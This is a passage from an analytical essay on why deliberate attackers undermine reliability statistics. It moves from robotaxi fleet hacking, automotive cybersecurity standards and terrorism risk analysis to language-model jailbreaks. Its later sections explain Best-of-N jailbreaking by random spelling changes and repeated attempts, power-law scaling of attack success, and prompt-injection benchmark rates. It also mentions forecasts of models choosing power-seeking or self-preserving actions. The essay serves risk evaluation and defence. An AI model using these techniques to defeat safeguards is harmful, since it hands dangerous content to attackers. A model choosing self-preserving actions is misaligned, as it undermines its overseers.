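An attacker who could send commands to the whole fleet might cause those 55 crashes in an afternoon. Waymo's cars together drive 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the 271 million miles in their safety record. An hour-long attack could undo the advantage built up over all those miles, and no one could have predicted it from the crash rate up to that point.

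In such an attack, the attacker would not need to be nearby, would not risk injury and could target more than one car at a time. They could still be arrested, but less easily if they were in another country. They could also gain more, since controlling a fleet would let them demand a ransom. The main remaining obstacle would be breaking in.

Walz's prank removed only some of these limits. It used the ordinary booking system, but it still took about one person per car and disrupted service only on nearby streets. The experts Hong cites expect modern attackers to target the systems around a robotaxi more often than its steering, though losing communications could still make the car worse at navigating safely. One of these experts, Louay Abdelkader of the vehicle-software company QNX, says that AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to find and exploit a weakness. QNX has a commercial interest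 in carmakers taking the threat seriously, but his claim is directly relevant because finding and exploiting a weakness is the one obstacle a remote attacker would still face.

Some newer driving models also accept instructions in words, which could give attackers another way to interfere. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two such models made by NVIDIA. They corrupted the written instruction with misspellings, scrambled words and odd capital letters, but did not change the camera images. In simulations based on 50 recorded scenes, the corrupted text pushed the car significantly further off course than normal in up to 72% of runs. Collisions also became more common.

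Those simulations suggest that a car which takes instructions in language can have some of a chatbot's weaknesses, and that an attacker who could alter the instructions would not need to be on the road. But the corruption was random at each step, so the result doesn't show what someone could achieve by searching for the most damaging wording. It also doesn't show that an outsider could alter the text in a working robotaxi, and a simple filter removed much of the effect.

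### How carmakers assess deliberate attacks

The car industry deals with these threats through separate standards for accidents, misuse and attacks on a vehicle's electronics, rather than relying on crash rates. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example because a car's sensors cannot identify what is in front of it. It includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver who stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system is on. Engineers have to consider whether such misuse could trigger a hazard and, if necessary, change the design.

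The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. The line between misuse and abuse isn't always clear. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy Santa Monica traffic* (June 2026) reported that teenagers had sat on the open window ledges of a moving robotaxi. A company that carries teenagers without a driver could reasonably foresee this, but the teenagers were clearly not using the car as intended.

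The international standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks on a vehicle's electronics. It defines risk by an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easy the attack would be to carry out. Engineers start with something worth protecting, such as the braking software, and work out what harm could follow from tampering with it. They then trace the sequences of actions, or attack paths, that could lead to that harm and rate the feasibility of each.

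*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how the feasibility of an attack path is rated high, medium, low or very low. The more effort the attack takes, the lower the rating. One permitted method uses five factors to assess effort, and the table applies them to two very different attacks. The entries are rough guesses for illustration, and carmakers would not actually rate an attack with a traffic cone under a cybersecurity standard.

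| | Putting a cone on a robotaxi | Sending false software to a whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds | Probably months |
| Expertise | None | Several kinds of specialist |
| Knowledge of the system | Anyone can see how the car reacts | Confidential technical details |
| Window of opportunity | Any empty car on the street | Access to a well-guarded update system |
| Equipment | A cone | Computers, perhaps special hardware |
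| Feasibility | High | Low or very low |
| Impact | One stopped car | Possibly many crashes at once |

None of the five factors is the number of attacks per million miles. The software company itemis explains in *Attack Feasibility* that "attackers don't roll dice", but choose the path that takes the least effort. If there are four ways to disable the brakes and three are extremely difficult, the fourth largely determines how safe the car is, so averaging the four would be misleading. Attacks on language models can also be measured by the effort they take.

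A feasibility rating relies on expert judgement, and it can go out of date even if the car stays the same. If Abdelkader is right about AI, attacks that once took specialists months may now take less time and skill, so engineers would have to rate them as more feasible than they did at launch.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which governs the approval of new vehicle types in many countries, requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The certificate lasts no more than three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect against the risks it finds and test whether the protections work. The approval authority then tests a vehicle too, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated as high.

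The manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles for attacks after they are on the road. At least once a year, it must report its findings, including any new kinds of attack, and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. The regulation does not set an acceptable number of successful attacks per million miles.

The regulation also covers some of the ways an attacker could reach many cars at once. Its list of threats includes attacks on company servers and false software updates, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover servers outside the vehicle. The United States has not joined the agreement under which countries apply the regulation. California has its own rules, which, according to Hong, require robotaxi companies to show that they can monitor and update their fleets safely and that they follow federal cybersecurity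 guidance.

None of these documents clearly covers a man who traps passengers by standing in front of their car. The cybersecurity rules largely don't apply, because he exploits no flaw in the electronics. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by "other road participants", and his behaviour seems foreseeable after several years of such incidents, but engineers could still class it as deliberate abuse and leave it out.

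## Why does an opponent upset reliability statistics?

The earlier formula gives a system's failure rate, *p*, as the sum of $P(x)\,F(x)$ over all inputs, where $P(x)$ is the chance that input *x* arrives and $F(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on it. Suppose the developer leaves the system alone, so *F* stays the same, but the input distribution changes from *P* to $P'$. The failure rate then changes by

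$$\sum_x \bigl(P'(x)-P(x)\bigr)\,F(x).$$

Ordinary drift changes *P* without regard to *F*. Snow falls on a city whether or not its robotaxis can handle it, and people ask a chatbot about a new tax law whether or not the model understands it. Some inputs that become more common are hard for the system and others are easy, so drift can lower the failure rate as well as raise it. An attacker uses what they learn about *F* to change *P*. They try some inputs, find ones that make the system fail and send more of them, so the terms in the sum no longer tend to cancel.

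### How far the rate can rise

A tester who doesn't know which inputs will become more common can still limit the damage, provided that no single input becomes very much more common. Suppose none becomes more than *k* times as likely as before, so that $P'(x) \le kP(x)$ for every *x*. Since *F* is never negative,

$$\sum_x P'(x)\,F(x) \;\le\; \sum_x kP(x)\,F(x) \;=\; kp.$$

The failure rate can therefore rise at most *k*-fold. If a system fails on one input in a million and *k* is 1,000, the new rate is at most one in a thousand. It reaches one in a thousand only if every input that can cause a failure becomes 1,000 times as likely.

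For cars, engineers can often defend a value of *k*. If a fleet drives 5% of its miles in rain and moves to a city where it will drive half of them in rain, *k* is 10. Even if it rained all the time, *k* could not exceed 20. (This assumes similar rain in both places, since a monsoon would be a different input.)

No such limit applies to an attacker who can type anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ ten-word strings, and ordinary users will send almost none of them. Suppose ordinary users would send a particular string once in $10^{15}$ prompts, but attackers discover that it works and send it until it makes up one prompt in a million. Then *k* is a billion. Multiplying a failure rate of one in a million by a billion gives 1,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. If ordinary users would never have sent the string, no finite *k* exists.

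Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted customers to be able to withdraw cash while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the cash machine could check it. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught others to do the same. No honest customer would ever present such a card, so the bank could have counted correct withdrawals for decades without learning anything about the flaw.

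A developer can't establish *k* by checking that this month's traffic looks much like last month's. If a trick phrase used to appear in one prompt in a billion and now appears in one in a million, its *k* is 1,000, although nearly all other traffic is unchanged. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves the general point. Two distributions can be almost identical on two standard measures of average difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, yet the worst result to expect in *N* uses can be far more severe under one than under the other if *N* is large enough. The proof needs only about two uses in every *N* to come from a much harsher distribution.

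The average over all users may nevertheless stay low. If attackers send a share *a* of all inputs and succeed with a share *s* of those, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-a)\,p + a\,s.$$

If attackers send one prompt in 10,000 and a fifth of their prompts succeed, an overall failure rate of one in a million rises to about 21 in a million, however large *k* is. The rate for ordinary users doesn't change, but the rate for attackers is one in five, even before they make repeated attempts at the same goal. The developer doesn't control *a*, the attackers' share of prompts, because one person with a script can send as many prompts as a small town. Zhao, who wants developers to assess language models with the methods of software reliability engineering, accepts that reliability claims do not replace a separate security argument.

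### Attacks that nobody has thought of yet

Littlewood and colleagues concluded in 1993 that security would never have the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers work with, because attackers would not keep to one distribution of inputs. As attackers get to know a system, attacks that once had no chance of occurring become likely, and attacks that have stopped looking promising become rarer. Reliability engineers also assume that they could in principle list every possible input, even if the list would be impractically long. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this for attacks, because an attacker's job is sometimes to invent what nobody has thought of.

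They also pointed out that an attacker can gain from a failed attempt. Their example is someone who guesses passwords at random without repeating a guess. If there are 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. After 900 wrong guesses, only 100 passwords remain, so the next guess has a 1% chance. If the system's owner applied the $3/n$ rule to those 900 failed attacks, the owner would conclude with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 0.33% of the time, but the next guess is three times as likely to succeed as that. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and here each failure improves the attacker's odds. The attacker could also sell the list of wrong guesses to someone else.

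Other attackers become less likely to succeed as they go on, because they try their most promising ideas first. Littlewood and colleagues thought that this and the effect of learning might roughly cancel out, leaving a steady chance of success for each unit of effort. They did not know whether this happened in practice, and suggested experiments to find out.

Anderson and Needham compare two imaginary computers. Murphy's computer, named after the joke that anything that can go wrong will, fails by accident. Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". It represents a network whose messages an opponent can read and alter. They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers prove their identity to one another. Even though a protocol may have only two to five messages, researchers took 12 years to notice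 a serious flaw in one well-known protocol and 17 years to notice an attack on another, which Needham had helped to design.

The 17-year-old flaw would hardly ever have caused a failure by accident. Anderson and Needham compare the attack to a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess. The player takes on two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and passes each one's moves to the other. In the attack on the protocol, Alice contacts an attacker, who then starts a second exchange with Bob while pretending to be her. He passes Bob's challenge to Alice, and her reply lets him complete the exchange. Alice and Bob both follow the rules. Random network errors would practically never re-encrypt and forward the right messages in the right order, so a protocol like this could have an almost perfect record and still be easy for someone who knew the attack to break.

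Most real attackers need much less ingenuity. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and prepaid electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. In one meter system, the designers had protected the value of the prepaid token but not the price per unit, so a forged token could keep a meter running almost forever. Testing with only genuine tokens would not have revealed this mistake, though a careful review might have.

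### What happens when the attacker knows the forecast

A defender could accept that attackers choose their targets and try to estimate the probability of each choice. The US Department of Homeland Security used a version of this approach, which Brown and Cox (2011) criticised in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. The department's method was based on probabilistic risk assessment, which was developed for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. The version for terrorism multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do.

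One difficulty is that an estimate of an attack's likelihood can change that likelihood if the attacker learns of it, whereas an earthquake forecast does not affect the earthquake. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens whichever one it is, so a random ranking would have predicted it equally well.

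Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the toll of either plan to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a defender using a conventional analysis would give it a probability of 100% and guard only against B.

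Now suppose the attacker can find out for certain beforehand whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they use it. Otherwise they switch to plan A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Guarding only against B saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where the attacker uses it, or 540,000 on average. Split defences save 800,000 lives in any successful attack. On average, that is 480,000 from plan B and 96,000 from plan A (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), or 576,000 in total.

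The best defence depends on what the attacker can investigate. Brown and Cox calculated the figures of 540,000 and 576,000 for an attacker who can investigate only B, and the other entries in the table follow from their assumptions. An attacker who can investigate both plans and finds that both would work chooses A.

| | Can investigate neither | Can investigate only B | Can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
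| Chance that the attacker tries A | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Lives saved by guarding only against B | 540,000 | 540,000 | 378,000 |
| Lives saved by splitting the defences | 480,000 | 576,000 | 576,000 |

Guarding only against B is right when the attacker has to guess, or when the attacker's research is too weak to make A look better than B. Splitting the defences has a fairly small advantage in the middle column, and would have none if a successful attack on split defences killed 250,000 people instead of 200,000. But a defender who doesn't know which column applies has no single correct probability for plan A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The expected toll is never above 144,000 with split defences, but could be as high as 342,000 if the defender guards only against B.

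Records of past attacks can mislead the defender too. Brown and Cox invented the following data on the success of two types of attack.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A has the better overall record only because the elite attackers have mostly used it, so a defender who sees only the totals will think that type A is the bigger danger. If the defender strengthens the defences against type A and all the attackers move to type B, their overall success rate will rise from 29% to about 49%, provided each group keeps its past success rate with type B. The totals accurately record what happened, but the defender's response changes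 which type each group attempts.

The same logic applies when there are many sites to protect. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) used a simplified mathematical model to find the best way to divide a limited budget among sites. The defender should concentrate spending where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. Spending in proportion to risk, a common practice, is not the best policy in either case.

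Suppose a disaster would do £100 million of damage at a harbour or £80 million at a power station, and the defender has £50 million, each pound of which prevents a pound of damage at the chosen site. If the threat is a storm that hits the harbour four times out of five and the power station otherwise, the defender should spend everything on the harbour, which brings the expected damage down to £56 million. But a saboteur who saw this would attack the power station and do £80 million of damage. Spending £35 million on the harbour and £15 million on the power station leaves £65 million of possible damage at each, so the saboteur gains nothing by choosing between them. Against the storm, though, splitting the money this way raises the expected damage by £9 million.

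### Can probability still be used?

Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 paper prompted Brown and Cox's criticism, thought that probabilities could be used to assess terrorism risk. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the person estimating them knows, whether the subject is terrorism, natural disasters or engineering failures. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems.

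Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Ezell had also mentioned a US military system for forecasting crises, with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the system that found a naive model could come close to the target largely by assuming that the future would resemble the recent past. A model based only on that assumption would miss every conflict that began or ended.

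The counterexamples show that an attacker's knowledge can make the conventional recommendation wrong, but because Brown and Cox made up the numbers, the examples do not show how often this happens or how serious the error is. Brown and Cox also used probabilities to reach their own answer. Ezell and colleagues were right that a defender with a limited budget has to judge somehow which attacks are more likely, but that judgement has to include how the attacker would respond to new information and to the defence.

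Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, offer a way to estimate how likely each attack is. The defender lists the possible attacks and works through the decision from the attacker's side. The defender doesn't know exactly how much the attacker values each outcome or how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed, so the method uses a range of plausible values for both. A computer can draw many combinations of values from these ranges and find the attacker's best option in each. If hijacking an aircraft is the best option in 30% of the combinations, the defender gives it a probability of 30%. If the attacker can see the defence before choosing, the defender repeats the calculation for each possible defence.

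A probability obtained this way can change as soon as the defence does, unlike a frequency taken from past attacks. Standard game theory can also model an opponent's response, but it usually assumes that both sides know a great deal about each other's aims and beliefs, which Rios and Rios Insua consider unrealistic for terrorism. Their method needs less shared knowledge, but it still requires reasonable guesses about the attacker's aims and a list of possible attacks, so it can't give a probability to a jailbreak that no one has invented.

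Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that attackers' inventiveness made them so different from nature. An attacker and a designer share much of their culture, so the designer may find the attacker's ideas easier to anticipate than the strangest things nature produces. Either way, the system's owner sees an input he hadn't thought of. They also suggested that if many attackers came one after another, each making only a small effort, the owner might see a fairly steady stream of attacks and could treat breaches much like random failures.

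Their first argument shows that surprise alone does not rule out statistics, since self-driving cars also meet situations nobody listed. But a jailbreak that works attracts more users, whereas a freak storm does not become more common because it caused a crash. The steady stream of attacks is plausible if attackers work separately and soon give up, but less so if they share what they learn, as the cash-machine thieves did. Littlewood and colleagues also raised that possibility and thought only evidence could settle the matter.

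The most precise defence of ordinary testing comes from nuclear safety, where engineers test the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, ask what such tests can prove if emergencies occur in different proportions from those in the tests. They divide emergencies into classes and, for each class, divide its share of real use by its share of the tests. The largest of these ratios is the same *k* as before, applied to classes instead of single inputs. The upper limit on the failure probability rises by at most about a factor of *k*.

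In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 0.1% of emergencies. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class could actually make up 10.2% of emergencies, *k* is 51 and the limit rises to about 5% (4% by an exact calculation). Running 300 extra tests in the rarest class lowers the limit in this case to about 0.2%. With 300 extra tests in every class, the original 0.1% limit holds as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

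Their formula can even cover an opponent who chooses the class, without needing a value of *k*. If any class might make up all of real use, the tester has to run about 3,000 successful tests in each, or 15,000 in total, to support the claim of one failure in 1,000. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) had already shown that testers can sometimes use how often a program runs each segment of its code to work out a maximum failure rate that holds for any change of profile. That approach would not help much with a language model, which runs largely the same code whatever the prompt.

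Bishop and Povyakalo's result requires a complete list of classes and, within each class, tests that resemble the real demands. Engineers testing reactor software can meet both conditions reasonably well, because they know the main kinds of emergency and nobody picks the exact temperature and pressure at which the software is most likely to fail. If "questions about chemistry" were a class of prompts, an attacker could pick the one wording in a billion that gets past the model's refusals, and 3,000 ordinary chemistry questions would probably not include anything like it. The tester could remove that choice by making every prompt its own class, but would then need 3,000 tests for each of the $10^{47}$ possible ten-word strings.

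## How can a rare failure become a near-certain one?

An attacker can make a rare failure likely just by trying often enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

When *p* is one in a million, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a million attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and three million have a 95% chance. A script running once a second would make a million attempts in under 12 days, unless the developer noticed and blocked it.

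The tester in the earlier example, who found no failures in 100,000 replies, could claim only that the failure rate was probably below 0.003%. If the true rate were just under that limit, an attacker who also made 100,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The failure rate in the first example stays at one in a million however many times the attacker tries. Repetition matters because refusals do the attacker so little harm. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions can ignore 999,999 refusals and keep the one useful answer.

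### When some requests are harder than others

So far, every request has had the same *p*. Real models refuse some harmful requests almost every time and others less reliably, and this variation changes the result even if the average *p* stays the same. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give it a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

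With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 49.5$, the mean chance of success per attempt is 1%. About half of the requests have a chance below 0.5%, and a tenth have a chance below 0.02%, while a few have a chance well above 1%. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, both for this mixture and for a set of requests that all have a chance of exactly 1%.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Chances vary, averaging 1% |
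|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 93% |

In the mixture, attempts on the easy requests succeed early, which leaves the hard ones. The first 100 attempts succeed on 43% of requests, but the next 100 add only another 13%.

After *N* attempts, the requests that still hold out are mostly those with a chance per attempt below about $1/N$. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance below some small value *x* is proportional to $x^\alpha$. The share still holding out therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Feng and colleagues derive the full expression for large *N*:

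$$\text{share holding out} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example, this comes to about $7/\sqrt{N}$, or 7% after 10,000 attempts. To halve the share that holds out, the attacker has to make four times as many attempts. A relationship like this, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, is called a power law.

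An attack's success rate on a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to its success rate over many, and the attack that does better at first can end up doing worse. Feng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with two attacks, one that randomly changed the letters of a request and one that used a language model trained to write attacks. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but were ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

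### From 0.6% to 78%

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of measuring success against the number of random variations tried. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of each. For each request, they sent altered versions to a model until one produced a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. An automated judge flagged possible successes, which the researchers then checked by hand.

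Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests (one in 159) when each was asked once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000, leaving 22% on which it still failed, much as the Beta example suggests. If all the requests had been equally hard, a method that succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them within 10,000.

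Part of the effect comes from randomness in how a language model chooses its words. A model that refuses a request 99 times may answer the identical request on the 100th. When Hughes and colleagues minimized this randomness, repeating each request unchanged 500 times helped very little. Varying the wording adds a second source of randomness. At the usual randomness setting, 500 varied attempts at each request succeeded on 68% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times as many as 500 unchanged repetitions. Even a successful wording worked only about a fifth of the time when sent again.

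The attack was also cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running it with 100 variations on GPT-4o at $9, for a success rate of 50%. Combining the random changes with another known jailbreak method cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results well for many models, and they used it to predict the attack's success rate after 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000. For written requests, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They tended to be too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

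The later Beta method needs fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues tried each request 100 times and predicted the success rate after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the Beta method's predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A more obvious method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true *p* and applies the formula for independent attempts, was off by an average of 12 points and never too high. It assigns a *p* of zero to any request for which all 100 attempts failed, although by the $3/n$ rule the true chance could be almost 3%. Feng and colleagues warn that the Beta method's fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one attack, so they may not apply if either changes.

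In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. In the earlier example, the exponent was 0.5. If it were 2, doubling the number of attempts would cut the share of requests that had not yet succeeded to a quarter of its previous value. Biroli found that the exponent rose with the number of attempts, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000. A bell curve for the logarithm of *p* fitted the results better than a Beta distribution. Under a bell curve, extremely hard requests are scarcer, so the last ones succeed after fewer attempts. This is worse for the developer, because a power law fitted to a small number of attempts will tend to understate how many requests succeed after a large number.

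When Biroli used the first 100 attempts to predict how many requests would survive up to 10,000, the new model was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was wrong by a factor of 1.7 for one language model and 1.9 for another, so the improvement is fairly small. The experiments covered only five small open models, and most of them added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. An ordinary user can't do that, although random spelling changes produced the same general pattern. The automated judge also flagged far too many replies as harmful. When people reviewed a sample from one model, they agreed with only 14% of its flags. A stricter judge, whose flags people accepted 79% of the time, gave much lower success rates, but the exponent still drifted upwards.

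*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) had reported a different departure from the power law, in which success grew slowly with repeated sampling alone but exponentially when the attacker also inserted adversarial text into the prompt. Biroli suspects that such exponential growth comes from testing too few requests. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve describes a single request with a fixed success rate *p* per attempt. Its chance of resisting *N* attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, the switch to exponential growth came later when the set of requests was larger, as this explanation predicts. Inserted text that made every request easier would make the switch come sooner, so both explanations could fit the same small test.

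### What current developers report

The newer figures mostly concern prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99%. The gap at 100 attempts shows again that some targets are much harder than others. Going from ten attempts to 100 reduced the share of unsuccessful attacks from 66% to 37%. If another tenfold increase reduced it by the same proportion, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time, or more often if the exponent rises as Biroli found.

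The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. In a public prompt-injection competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, which was about a ninth of its single-attempt rate in Gray Swan's benchmark. Anyone could enter the competition, and its figures include failed experiments as well as polished attacks, so 0.5% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an expert's best attack works.

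More recent Claude models have done much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. But progress against one kind of attacker evidently doesn't guarantee progress against another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to direct harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

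The 2.0% figure for Opus 5, measured at 15 attempts, is a poor guide to what would happen after 1,000. If every target in the test were equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.13%, and 1,000 attempts would succeed against 74% of them. If 2% of the targets were easy and the rest impossible, 1,000 attempts would succeed against only 2%. Both possibilities give the same result at 15 attempts, so a developer would have to publish results for several numbers of attempts to show which is closer to the truth.

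In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, which operate web pages on a user's behalf, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an attacker might choose, the $3/n$ rule would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the true success rate.

Changing the attack can matter more than adding attempts. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 when the model was working as a coding assistant. In the other test, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts only 5.5% of the time. Additional safeguards around the model reduced the adaptive tool's success rate to 2.09%.

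### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A developer can't run a billion test queries before each release, but may be able to estimate what they would reveal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It relies on the fact that a query that produces a safe answer once might still have a small chance of producing a harmful one when asked again.

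The first step is to measure the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. A tester can send one query many times and count the harmful answers. If the harmful answer is a particular sentence, it is quicker to calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A test of 1,000 queries that produces no harmful answers can therefore yield 1,000 different probabilities, some much higher than others.

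The next step is to look at the highest probabilities, because most of the risk usually comes from a few queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability level that only one query in *n* reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, $Q(100)$ is roughly the tenth-highest probability and $Q(1{,}000)$ roughly the highest. The developer wants to know $Q(100{,}000)$, which the test is too small to measure directly.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests how to extend the pattern. For many distributions, the highest values of a suitably transformed quantity follow a simple form. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, plot the scores against the logarithm of *n*, and fit a straight line to the ten highest. They then extend the line to make forecasts for larger *n*.

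Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-9}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*, so the forecast is $10^{-4}$ for 10,000 queries and about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for 100,000. The worst query in the test would produce a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but the worst of 100,000 is forecast to do so about once in 500.

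To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

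Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, though a model might express the same meaning in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for a key term. They predicted whether any query would produce the term in more than half of its answers, and were correct 75% of the time.

As Jones and colleagues state, the method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. A forecast for 100,000 queries covers 100,000 further draws from the same source, but not jailbreaks in a style that the source never produces. An attacker who discovered the worst query in the example above would send it repeatedly, and 1,000 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer with a probability of well over 80%.

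The first assumption is more reasonable for ordinary use. Businesses give a model a role, such as health assistant, because they want an assistant, so a developer might reasonably collect a representative sample of these roles. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 descriptions of such roles and forecast how likely the worst one was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were wrong by an average of five percentage points.

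### Searching with feedback

Random attacks are inefficient because they don't use what earlier attempts revealed. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at the correct digit, the thief can solve the wheels one at a time in at most 40 tries.

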